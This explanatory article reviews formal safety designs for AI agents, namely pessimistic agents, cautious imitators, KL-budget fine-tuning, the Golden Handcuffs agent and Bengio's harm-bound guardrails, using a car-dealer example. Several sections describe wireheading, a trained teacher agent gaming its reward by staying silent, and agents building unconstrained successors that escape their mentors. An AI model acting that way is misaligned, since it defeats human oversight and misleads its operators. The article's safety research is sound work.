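Cohen and Hutter regard the factor $w(\mu)$ as a minor problem, because the designers could let the mentor act for a long time first and use the resulting posterior as the prior. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.9, $1-\beta$ could be 90 times larger, or 4.5 in 100,000. But letting the mentor act first cannot improve $c_E$, because no data can distinguish the copy from the true model before $E$ happens.

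A $c_E$ of 0.001 is also generous. Theories of this kind commonly halve a model's prior for each extra bit in its program. Under that assumption, 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about ten extra bits to recognise, hardly more than one character of text. If the event takes 100 extra bits, $c_E$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and with $w(\mu)$ back at 0.01, $1-\beta$ would have to be below $4 \times 10^{-34}$.

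Designers can leave the harm undescribed, but they have to guess how long a description of it would be. In the post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen says that designers need to know only an upper limit on the computational complexity of the bad outcome. That limit is enough to get the copy into the class of models. To choose $\beta$, though, they also need a lower limit on $c_E$, and Cohen says that more complex events require a higher $\beta$.

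In return, one choice of $\beta$ covers every event with a $c_E$ of at least 0.001 simultaneously. The proof fails only if the true model's weight falls too far. That condition is the same for every event, so the 5 per cent is the total chance of failure across all of them. The number of events is limited, however, because the priors sum to one, so at most 100,000 different copies can start with a weight of 0.00001 or more.

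Much less pessimism may be enough when an ordinary model already predicts low reward for the harm. Cohen and Hutter's informal appendix gives the example of *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of whatever determines its reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. One model predicts that reward equals the number entered at the keyboard, and another that it depends on how satisfied the operators are. Both fit the evidence so far. Under the keyboard model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard, and keeping control of it could mean taking over a great deal else. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try this just to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set would assign the plan no more value than it has under the satisfaction model, which is presumably little. If the satisfaction model has a weight of 0.2, any $\beta$ above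 0.8 keeps it in the set. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as a plausible motivation for pessimism.

### Events without an ontology

The copy $\mu_E$ requires only a program that takes a history, which all the world models share, and outputs yes or no. It doesn't require a concept of death or deception. Even if the true model of the dealership describes it only in clicks and payments, its copy can cut the reward to zero at the first message that leaves out a known collision, because the message's text is part of the history.

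Some harms do not show up in the history. If two buyers send the same replies and only one is deceived, the histories are identical and no event can separate the two cases. The closest available event is the set of histories after which deception is likely.

The theorem covers only actions that cause $E$ immediately, so the agent can still bring about $E$ after a delay. Suppose an action would make $E$ unavoidable 100 steps later. The copy predicts normal rewards until then. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and full reward for those 100 steps, the action has a value of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63, so the agent may well take it. At the hundredth step, every available action causes $E$ and the worst-case value of every policy is zero. The agent therefore defers to the mentor, whose action causes $E$. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent did not choose the final action.

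In the same post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen answers by defining another event, "the agent takes an action that eventually causes $E$ with probability at least $p$". This event happens when the agent acts, so the theorem applies to it. Cohen acknowledges that the new event may not fall in the same complexity class as $E$. Checking whether an action will eventually cause $E$ requires predicting the future, while checking whether a collision went unmentioned only requires reading the history.

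### Novelty, good and bad

The proof does not depend on $E$ being bad. If the dealer's agent has never sold a car to a buyer abroad, pessimism can block the first such sale just as it blocks the first fraud. Some new events are also unavoidable. "The agent takes its millionth action" is a simple event, and any action at that step will cause it. If the corresponding copy is still in the plausible set, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent hands that step to the mentor. The reward then arrives as usual, which refutes the copy, and the agent carries on.

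In the same way, a mentor's lapse can weaken the protection against a real harm. If a salesperson acting as mentor leaves out a collision and still earns a reward, this refutes the copy that predicted zero reward after the first omission. A second omission has also never happened and has its own copy, so the agent isn't free to imitate the lapse immediately. But the copies for the second, third and hundredth omissions must share a total prior of at most one, so their weights eventually drop too low to keep them in the set. A mentor who habitually omits collisions will therefore eventually remove the theorem's protection against the agent doing the same. The guarantee is better suited to catastrophes, which no sensible mentor would ever have caused, than to everyday misconduct.

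Rohin Shah, who was summarising the paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied to the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent that he liked the general approach. He considered it an underrated point that preventing AI systems from doing drastic things in new situations would in some sense be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. But he compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, and doubted that any method that ignores human values could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen had already written that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism, which Shah took to mean that the agent might always defer to the mentor.

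### Matching the mentor

In the long run, the agent does not always defer. Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, which hold with probability 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have priors above zero:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_t)\Big) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t \to 0$$

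Here $\pi^{\beta}$ is the pessimistic policy, $\pi^{m}$ is the mentor's policy and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent defers to the mentor at step $t$. So the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers shrinks to zero.

The proof starts from the agent's own behaviour. A world model either comes to predict the consequences of that behaviour correctly or loses its weight, so the models in the plausible set converge on the true consequences of what the agent does. The proof then turns to actions the agent doesn't take. If the mentor's way of acting stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep drawing models in which the mentor received more reward. Its probability of deferring would therefore not shrink to zero, and it would keep seeing where the mentor's actions led. Its models would then predict the results of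 those actions correctly too, and the agent would adopt them itself, unless their advantage came later than the period it had observed. Repeating the argument pushes the advantage further into the future, until discounting makes it negligible.

Neither result gives a convergence rate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which redesigns the agent, lists this among the weaknesses of the original. Even if the probability of asking the mentor for help shrinks to zero, the agent may never stop asking. For example, if it asked independently at each step $t$ with probability $1/t$, it would still ask infinitely often.

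The comparison with the mentor is also a weaker standard than it first appears, because both values start from the same history $h_t$, which includes any mistakes the agent has already made. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) classifies guarantees of this kind as relative to earlier errors. If the agent's early mistakes drive away half the dealer's customers, the result guarantees only that the agent will eventually do as well as the mentor would with the remaining half.

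The agent settles for a mentor's standard because aiming for the best possible policy is dangerous. To be sure of approaching that policy in an unknown environment, an agent must eventually try every sequence of actions, including ones it can't recover from. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports that nobody has found a formal guarantee that is stronger than matching a benchmark such as a mentor but doesn't doom the agent to destruction or incapacitation.

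Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that, in general, an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. To match the mentor's standard safely while asking fewer and fewer questions, they assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in a standard sense. Cohen and Hutter rely instead on the prior. Their safety bound weakens as the prior weight $w(\mu)$ shrinks, so for any fixed $\beta$ it guarantees nothing in environments that the agent initially considered very unlikely.

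Cohen and Hutter acknowledge in their appendix that an agent that only learned to imitate the mentor could also be expected to match the mentor while asking fewer and fewer questions. They think the pessimistic agent is still worth having because it could do much better than some mentors, but they argue this only informally. Roughly speaking, a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99 per cent certain, and they suggest, with some hesitation, that people miss such patterns "very often". But the worked example above required 99.99995 per cent pessimism, and an agent that pessimistic might ignore a pattern that was 99 per cent certain. The argument for outperforming people therefore depends on a very different value of $\beta$ from the argument for safety.

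### Staying distinguishable from the mentor

The precedent theorem has a corollary titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability. The mentor never causes $E$, by definition, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent is probably never the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. The probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as $\beta$ does, provided that a program can check for such actions with little enough computation. The corollary does not cover actions that the mentor would take even one time in a billion.

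Even an extremely pessimistic agent can behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

This follows from the performance result, which requires the agent's policy to eventually have a value of at least 3/4 from every point in the history, including points where it is about to choose tails. Strict alternation has a value of only about 0.74 when it starts from tails with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the agent has to choose heads more than half the time.

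Suppose an observer sees only the choices and starts out undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. Let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the chance of $E$ would be at most 1 in 99, again by Doob's inequality. With the pessimistic agent, $E$ is certain to happen if the hypothesised bias is small enough.

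This looks like a contradiction. $E$ is an unprecedented event that can be checked by counting, so with $\beta$ high enough the agent should probably never be the first to cause it. Both results can hold only if the mentor makes the choice that causes $E$. The agent's extra heads bring the observer close to certainty, the agent defers, and eventually the mentor's fair coin comes up heads and $E$ occurs.

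Cohen and Hutter say that if the mentor won't cause a catastrophe, it probably won't ever happen. For that to be true, the mentor must avoid the catastrophe from any position in which the agent might hand over control, including positions the mentor wouldn't have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same problem for their own design, where each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. They say researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

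## How have later designs built in the same caution?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent estimates its reward using the least favourable of its plausible world models. Later designs also use a mentor, but they apply the caution differently. Two of them apply it to predictions of what the mentor would do. The most recent builds it into the scale of rewards, so the agent does not need to take a minimum over models.

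### Acting only as far as the models agree

An agent that only imitates its mentor doesn't need a reward or a model of the environment, but it has to predict the mentor, and at first it can't. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the mentor. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

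Suppose the car dealer's agent has two plausible models of the salesperson it imitates.

| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the collision | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offer a test drive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave out the collision | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask the salesperson | – | – | 0.2 |

If the first model is correct, the salesperson never leaves out the collision, and neither does the imitator. An imitator that averaged the two models with equal weights would leave it out one time in ten.

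A model belongs to the plausible set if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every likelier model. The true model of the mentor stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. While it is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the mentor would never take. The imitator's probability of asking for help also shrinks over time, because the cubes of that probability at each step have a finite expected sum over its lifetime.

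The theorem's bound on that sum is enormous, even for a toy example in which the imitator stands in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of her, and if they have equal priors, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which call for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

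Cohen and colleagues also prove that events the mentor would be very unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator, but this bound contains the same huge constant. Over the whole toy run, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, so in practice it covers only what the mentor would never do. It also requires the true-model assumption to hold for the mentor, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts.

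### A budget for departing from an imitator

Developers of language models usually want something better than imitation. They start from a *base policy*, a model that only predicts text, and train it further to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the base. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

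where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\beta$ here stands for the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Making an outcome certain costs $\ln(1/p)$ nats if the base policy gives it probability $p$, so 10 nats will buy an outcome with a base probability of one in 22,026. An outcome with a base probability of zero costs infinitely much. If the base policy were the mentor's own policy, no budget would pay for something the mentor would never do.

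But developers have only an imitation of the mentor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the protection can fail if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all its models. Suppose the salesperson would never forge a history report, but half the imitator's weight is on a model that gives forgery a probability of 0.001. The average is 0.0005, so forging a report with certainty adds $\ln 2000$, or 7.6 nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. The permissive model keeps this divergence finite, so a limit on it can fail to prevent the forgery.

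New situations make this much worse, and the proof uses a construction like the one in the precedent theorem. For any model of the mentor and any unprecedented event $E$, there is an altered copy that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and then predicts that the mentor will do whatever earns the agent nearly the maximum reward. The copy's program is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, enough to describe $E$, the reward and the target reward level. Its prior is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, and observations before $E$ can't change that ratio. Once $E$ happens, the imitator has to give the reward-seeking policy at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its predictions. The agent can then follow that policy for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats. A limit of 20 nats would allow a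 $\Delta$ of 28 bits.

In the precedent theorem, the altered copy restrains the agent because the agent acts on the worst case. Here every copy contributes to an average, and the copies that predict the mentor will misbehave allow misbehaviour.

More training data hardly helps. The bound depends on how long the imitator has watched the mentor only because the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that first happened to you in your second month of life. The theorem is alarming only if policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful, for example because they involve seizing control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier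 work to support that premise.

A different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, for instance, limits how much probability the agent can move from some actions to others. Even if the base were a perfect copy of the mentor, the agent could move all the probability the limit allows to a harmful action the mentor would never take.

The proposed remedy is to keep the KL budget but replace the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one described above. If the true model of the mentor is in the plausible set, the lowest probability in the set is never higher than the mentor's own, so

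$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{m})$$

where $\pi_\alpha$ is the cautious imitator and $\pi^{m}$ the mentor's policy. Any policy within budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the mentor. In the forgery example, the lowest probability is zero, and no budget is large enough. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When the plausible models disagree widely, there may be no affordable policy at all, so the agent must be able to decline to act, ideally by asking for help.

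### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the failure in a real language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward is how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rates the student's replies. Mixtral-8x7B, a model that only predicts text, writes the student's lines and also serves as the base policy. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent may diverge from the base policy by a total of either 10 or 20 nats. The more common method, a fixed penalty per token, worked badly in their attempts because it either had no effect on the agent or kept it from starting to learn. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

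The agents learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the student usually doesn't reply when the teacher says nothing. Silence is unlikely at first, so the agent uses most of its budget on the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicts more silence, and continuing uses almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switches from double to single spacing, which makes room for more replies and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, the budget is too small for the spacing change, and the agent is only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

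GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. It rated the trained agent with the smaller budget above the other in 82.3 per cent.

Ten nats should allow only behaviour that the base policy shows at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. But they didn't count such conversations. Mixtral presumably learned from text of all kinds, and blank turns may be more common in that text than in lessons.

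When conversations were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the budget per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into a simple pattern. It doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The theorem requires this, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified it. They also couldn't test the remedy, because nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator at this scale.

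### A reward that never arrives

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent goes back to maximising reward, and averages over all its world models in the ordinary Bayesian way. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent is cautious because its prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Setting $L$ to a million has the same effect as rescaling every real reward into the top millionth of the range the agent considers possible.

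An agent that has long received good rewards has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If a plan leads to $-L$ forever with probability $p$, its value is at most

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p L = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

If $L$ is a million, this falls to $-1$ when $p$ is about two in a million. A larger commission can't make up for it, because no reward exceeds 1.

Whenever the best policy the agent can find has a predicted value of $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the next action. There can be several mentors, either people or trusted AI policies. Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from strategies it would be too cautious to try. If no mentor is in charge at step $t$, one takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

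The mentors' random takeovers become rare very slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and a new one starts with probability 0.01 at each step when no takeover is under way, so mentors are in charge about 70 per cent of the time. Their share falls to about a quarter at step one billion and 4 per cent at step one trillion.

### Measuring how new a moment is

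To show when the agent hands over, Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity*, an idea from earlier work in computability theory. Imagine a program that reads the history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and must halt at exactly the present moment. The stopping complexity of the moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this:

$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ halts after reading exactly } x\,\}$$

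The rule "halt at the first message that leaves out a known collision" is short, so the moment after the first such message has low stopping complexity. An ordinary moment might need a rule such as "halt after message 48,317", which must include the number. If $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$, the moment when $E$ first happens has a stopping complexity of at most $K(E)$ plus a constant.

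A related quantity, the *stopping probability* $M_{\text{stop}}(x)$, is the probability that a program made of random bits halts exactly at $x$. Random bits are more likely to produce a simple halting rule than a complex one, so novel moments, which a simple rule can pick out, have high stopping probabilities. These probabilities add up to less than one along any one history, so fewer than a thousand moments in it can have a stopping probability of a thousandth or more.

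The agent's prior is also a computer running random bits, and the safety proof exploits this. Some of the programs it might run consist of a short fixed wrapper, an ordinary model of the environment and a halting rule. The wrapper passes on the model's predictions until the halting rule halts, and predicts a reward of $-L$ forever afterwards. A random program begins with the wrapper with probability $2^{-i}$, where $i$ is the wrapper's length in bits, and its halting rule halts exactly now with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. Until now the wrapper has made no difference to the predictions, so the evidence cannot count against it. The agent must therefore give permanent disaster a probability of at least $2^{-i} M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, which limits the value of its best policy:

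$$V^*(h) \;\le\; 1 - (L+1)\, 2^{-i} M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

If the moment is new enough, the right-hand side is $-1$ or less and a mentor takes over. The inequality also holds for a history that ends in an action the agent is considering. The agent acts for itself only if its best action is worth more than $-1$, so it never chooses one that would make the moment that new. It follows that the optimising policy is never the first to cause $E$ if

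$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that covers the wrapper and other fixed overheads.

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem holds only with some probability, and its guarantee weakens as the prior weight of the true environment shrinks. The new result holds with certainty and does not depend on that weight. Its proof does not use the true-model assumption, because the wrapped programs are in the prior whatever the world is like. The performance results do need that assumption.

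As with the pessimistic agent, the protection can continue after a mentor makes a mistake. If $L$ is 1,024 times larger than the result requires, the optimising policy cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences of $E$.

If the mentors are short programs, $E$ can be "an action that every mentor gives zero probability", and the agent will never take such an action. But a program that predicts a human mentor would be long, and because its length goes into the exponent, $L$ would be astronomically large.

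### The price of a twenty-bit event

Ebtekar and Cohen do not give a value for $C$. If we set $C = 0$ for illustration, an event that takes 20 bits to recognise needs an $L$ of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and each additional bit doubles $L$.

A larger $L$ makes the agent hand over more often. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which low predicted value calls in a mentor, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

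$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. For the 20-bit event, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, that is about 7 billion steps. At one action a second, a mentor would be busy for about 230 years. An event of 40 bits raises the bound to more than 7 quadrillion. These are upper limits, and the real number might be far smaller, as it was for the imitator that helped the travel agent. But they do not include the random takeovers.

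The agent also learns to keep up with its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as *regret*, meaning the shortfall against that mentor, of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ after $T$ steps, for any $\epsilon > 0$. More exactly, the theorem counts the steps from which the agent's expected future reward is lower than the best mentor's by at least $\epsilon$:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of such steps up to } T\big]}{T^{2/3+\epsilon}} = 0$$

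The comparison leaves out mentors with a negligible chance of being selected. Because $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ grows more slowly than $T$ for small $\epsilon$, the share of steps on which the agent falls short tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate for their agent and could compare it with only one mentor.

However, the rate is of little use over any realistic lifetime, because the constants in the underlying bound grow with $L^2$. The bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, but each shortfall is at most 1, so that sum can never exceed $T$ anyway. With the numbers above and a single mentor, the bound drops below $T$ only after about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps.

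### Averaging instead of taking the minimum

Under an explicit minimum, any model in the plausible set can block an action on its own, and models outside the set have no influence. In the Golden Handcuffs agent, a model's influence is its weight multiplied by how bad an outcome it predicts, so $L$ serves as the cut-off. Either rule can block an action that the other allows.

Suppose an advertising campaign would earn 0.9 according to most models and nothing according to one with a weight of 0.01. If that model is in the plausible set, the worst case is zero and a pessimistic agent refuses. The Golden Handcuffs agent uses the average, which is 0.89, so it may go ahead. Now suppose the dissenting model has a weight of only one in 100,000 but predicts $-L$ forever, where $L$ is a million. An agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic would normally leave this model out of its plausible set, but the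 average falls to about $-9$, so the Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor. It therefore tolerates ordinary losses but reacts very strongly to small chances of the one extreme outcome.

Averaging also makes it easier, at least in principle, to choose the agent's actions, because there is no separate search for the worst model. Ebtekar and Cohen present this as an advantage over rules that take a minimum across several priors. They want the agent to cope with *Knightian uncertainty*, where it has no learned model of a situation to get probabilities from, while still following ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

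Averaging loses the protection against convenient models that a minimum provides. If the probability of permanent disaster is four in a million and $L$ is a million, the value is at most about $-3$ and a mentor takes over. Adding permissive models until they hold three quarters of the weight cuts the probability to one in a million and raises that limit to about zero, so the agent could act for itself. The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids this only because its designers fix the prior in advance. An approximation that let training reshape the prior would lose that safeguard.

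### What the handcuffs leave open

No computer can run the agent as defined, because its prior covers every possible program, including those that never finish. Ebtekar and Cohen say the algorithm would still be very slow with computing limits like Cohen and Hutter's. They hope neural networks already approximate this kind of prior well enough for existing methods to work. They report no experiments, and say experiments are needed to show whether developers can balance performance and safety well enough for real tasks.

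Like the pessimistic agent, this one cannot tell good novelty from bad, which limits it most where it could outperform its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

The last problem they raise is that the agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints. A mentor can take over from the original agent and even shut it down, but may still be unable to stop the successor.

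The agent has no direct reason to build a successor just to escape its mentors, because its optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing, and so makes no effort to protect it. But the dealer's agent could still have a commercial reason to build successors, since ten copies of a simple sales program might answer more enquiries than one cautious agent, and nothing in its reward requires the copies to have mentors.

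The safety result might prevent this. "The agent has just started another agent" is an event, and if no mentor has ever caused it and $L$ is large enough, the optimising policy won't be the first to cause it. But a program that recognises another agent in a history of messages and commands could be very long, and $L$ doubles with every bit of the program's length. Mentors also often start harmless programs. If a salesperson has already set up an automatic reply to enquiries, then "started a program that answers customers" has a precedent, and only a longer description could distinguish the automatic reply from a successor that deceives customers.

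## How does a Bayesian harm bound decide which actions to block?

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent avoid harm by being cautious about anything new, even when it is harmless. Bengio and colleagues return to an explicit harm variable and use a guardrail that is separate from the agent. The guardrail permits or blocks each action the agent proposes, based on an upper bound on the action's probability of harm.

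The bound is set by whichever theory predicts the most harm from an action. If every theory counted, at least one would predict disaster from any action, so the guardrail also has to consider how well each theory fits the evidence. In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed that an AI should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm from it. The later paper defines "plausible" precisely in two ways, one for data from a fixed source and one for data that depend on what the agent does.

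### Data from a fixed source

The simpler version assumes independent and identically distributed data, meaning each observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. An agent's experience rarely fits this assumption, because its actions affect what it sees next. Designers could approximate it by running a fixed policy many times and picking recorded steps at random.

With such data, a theorem by Doob guarantees that the posterior weight of the true model approaches 1, so from some point on the true model outweighs every other. The theorem requires a countable set of models, a prior probability above zero for the true one, and no two models that make identical predictions about the data.

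The guardrail judges each action by a cautious model, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm:

$$\tilde{\nu} = \arg\max_{\nu}\; w(\nu \mid h_t)\, P_\nu(H=1 \mid h_t, a)$$

In the car dealer example, the products for the informed, hasty and trusting buyers were 0.006, 0.006 and 0.060. The cautious model is the trusting buyer, and the guardrail uses that model's harm probability, 0.6, as its estimate.

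Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations $N$, the cautious model always predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The guardrail picks the cautious model because it has the largest product of weight and predicted harm, so its product is at least as large as the true model's. After $N$ observations no model has more weight than the true one, so the cautious model must predict at least as much harm to have a product that large.

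The theorem gives no value for $N$, and nothing in the data shows when the agent has passed it. Suppose that, before then, the true model has a weight of 0.01 and gives harm a probability of 0.5, while its only rival has a weight of 0.99 and gives harm a probability of 0.01. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.005 for the true model and 0.0099 for the rival. The guardrail therefore uses the rival's estimate of 0.01, which is a fiftieth of the true probability.

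More data will correct this, but the designers can't calculate how quickly, because that depends on the true model, which they don't know. The logarithm of the ratio between the two weights shifts in the true model's favour by an average of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu)$ per observation, where $\mu$ is the true model and $\nu$ the rival. In this example the ratio has to roughly double before the true model has the larger product. That takes around 70 observations if the divergence is 0.01 nats, and around 7,000 if it is 0.0001 nats.

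The condition that no two models make identical predictions also matters. Suppose two models agree about all the data but disagree about harm, as could happen with a deception that nobody ever notices. The true model has a weight of 0.2 and predicts harm with probability 0.15, while the other has a weight of 0.8 and predicts harm with probability 0.05. No observation can change those weights. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.03 and 0.04, so the guardrail will always use the second model's estimate of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, it will keep allowing an action it should block.

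### Data that depend on the agent

If the agent's choices influence its data, the true model may never gain the most weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that its weight is unlikely ever to fall very far. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem relies on the same fact.

When the agent observes $z$, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by $P_\mu(z)/\bar{P}(z)$, where $\bar{P}(z)$ is the average probability of $z$ across all the models, weighted by their posteriors. (Every probability here is conditional on the history so far.) The inverse of the weight is therefore multiplied by $\bar{P}(z)/P_\mu(z)$. The true model generates the data, so the expected inverse weight after one more observation is

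$$\sum_{z:\,P_\mu(z)>0} P_\mu(z)\,\frac{\bar{P}(z)}{P_\mu(z)}\,\frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h_t)} \;=\; \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h_t)} \sum_{z:\,P_\mu(z)>0} \bar{P}(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid h_t)}$$

The true model's probabilities cancel, and the remaining sum can't exceed 1 because $\bar{P}$ is a probability distribution. The inverse weight is therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next.

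Suppose there are two models, each with a weight of 0.5. The next customer complains with probability 0.2 under the true model and 0.6 under the other. A complaint would lower the true model's weight to 0.25, and no complaint would raise it to two thirds. The inverse of that weight therefore starts at 2 and moves to 4 with probability 0.2 or to 1.5 with probability 0.8. Its expected value after the next customer is $0.8 + 1.2 = 2$, the same as its starting value.

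An inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high such a quantity can climb. If it is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$. The inverse weight starts at $1/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the true model's prior. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta\, w(\mu))$ gives a probability of at most $\delta$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

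$$w(\mu \mid h_t) \ge \delta\, w(\mu) \quad \text{for all } t$$

In general, nobody can improve on this. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two models and observations of 0 or 1. Under the true model, the first observation has probability $\delta$ of being 1, while under the other model it is certain to be 1. Both models treat every later observation as a fair coin flip. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and the true model has a prior of 0.001. The first observation then has a 1 in 20 chance of being 1. If it is 1, the true model's weight falls to about 0.00005 and stays there, because the two models make the same predictions from then on. A guardrail therefore can't rely on the true model eventually having the most weight.

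### The α set

To use this result, the guardrail needs a set of models that is certain to include any model with enough weight. It lists them from the highest posterior weight to the lowest, as $\nu_1, \nu_2, \nu_3$ and so on, and picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The *α set* contains the model $\nu_n$ if

$$w(\nu_n \mid h_t) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\nu_m \mid h_t)$$

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator applies this test to models of its mentor. The weights shrink and the running total on the right grows further down the list, so every model below the first one that fails also fails.

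In the car dealer example, the models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Dividing each weight by its running total gives 1, 1/3 and 1/10. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains all three models, and the guardrail blocks the message because the trusting buyer model's harm estimate is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that model drops out of the set, the highest estimate falls to 0.02, and the guardrail lets the message through.

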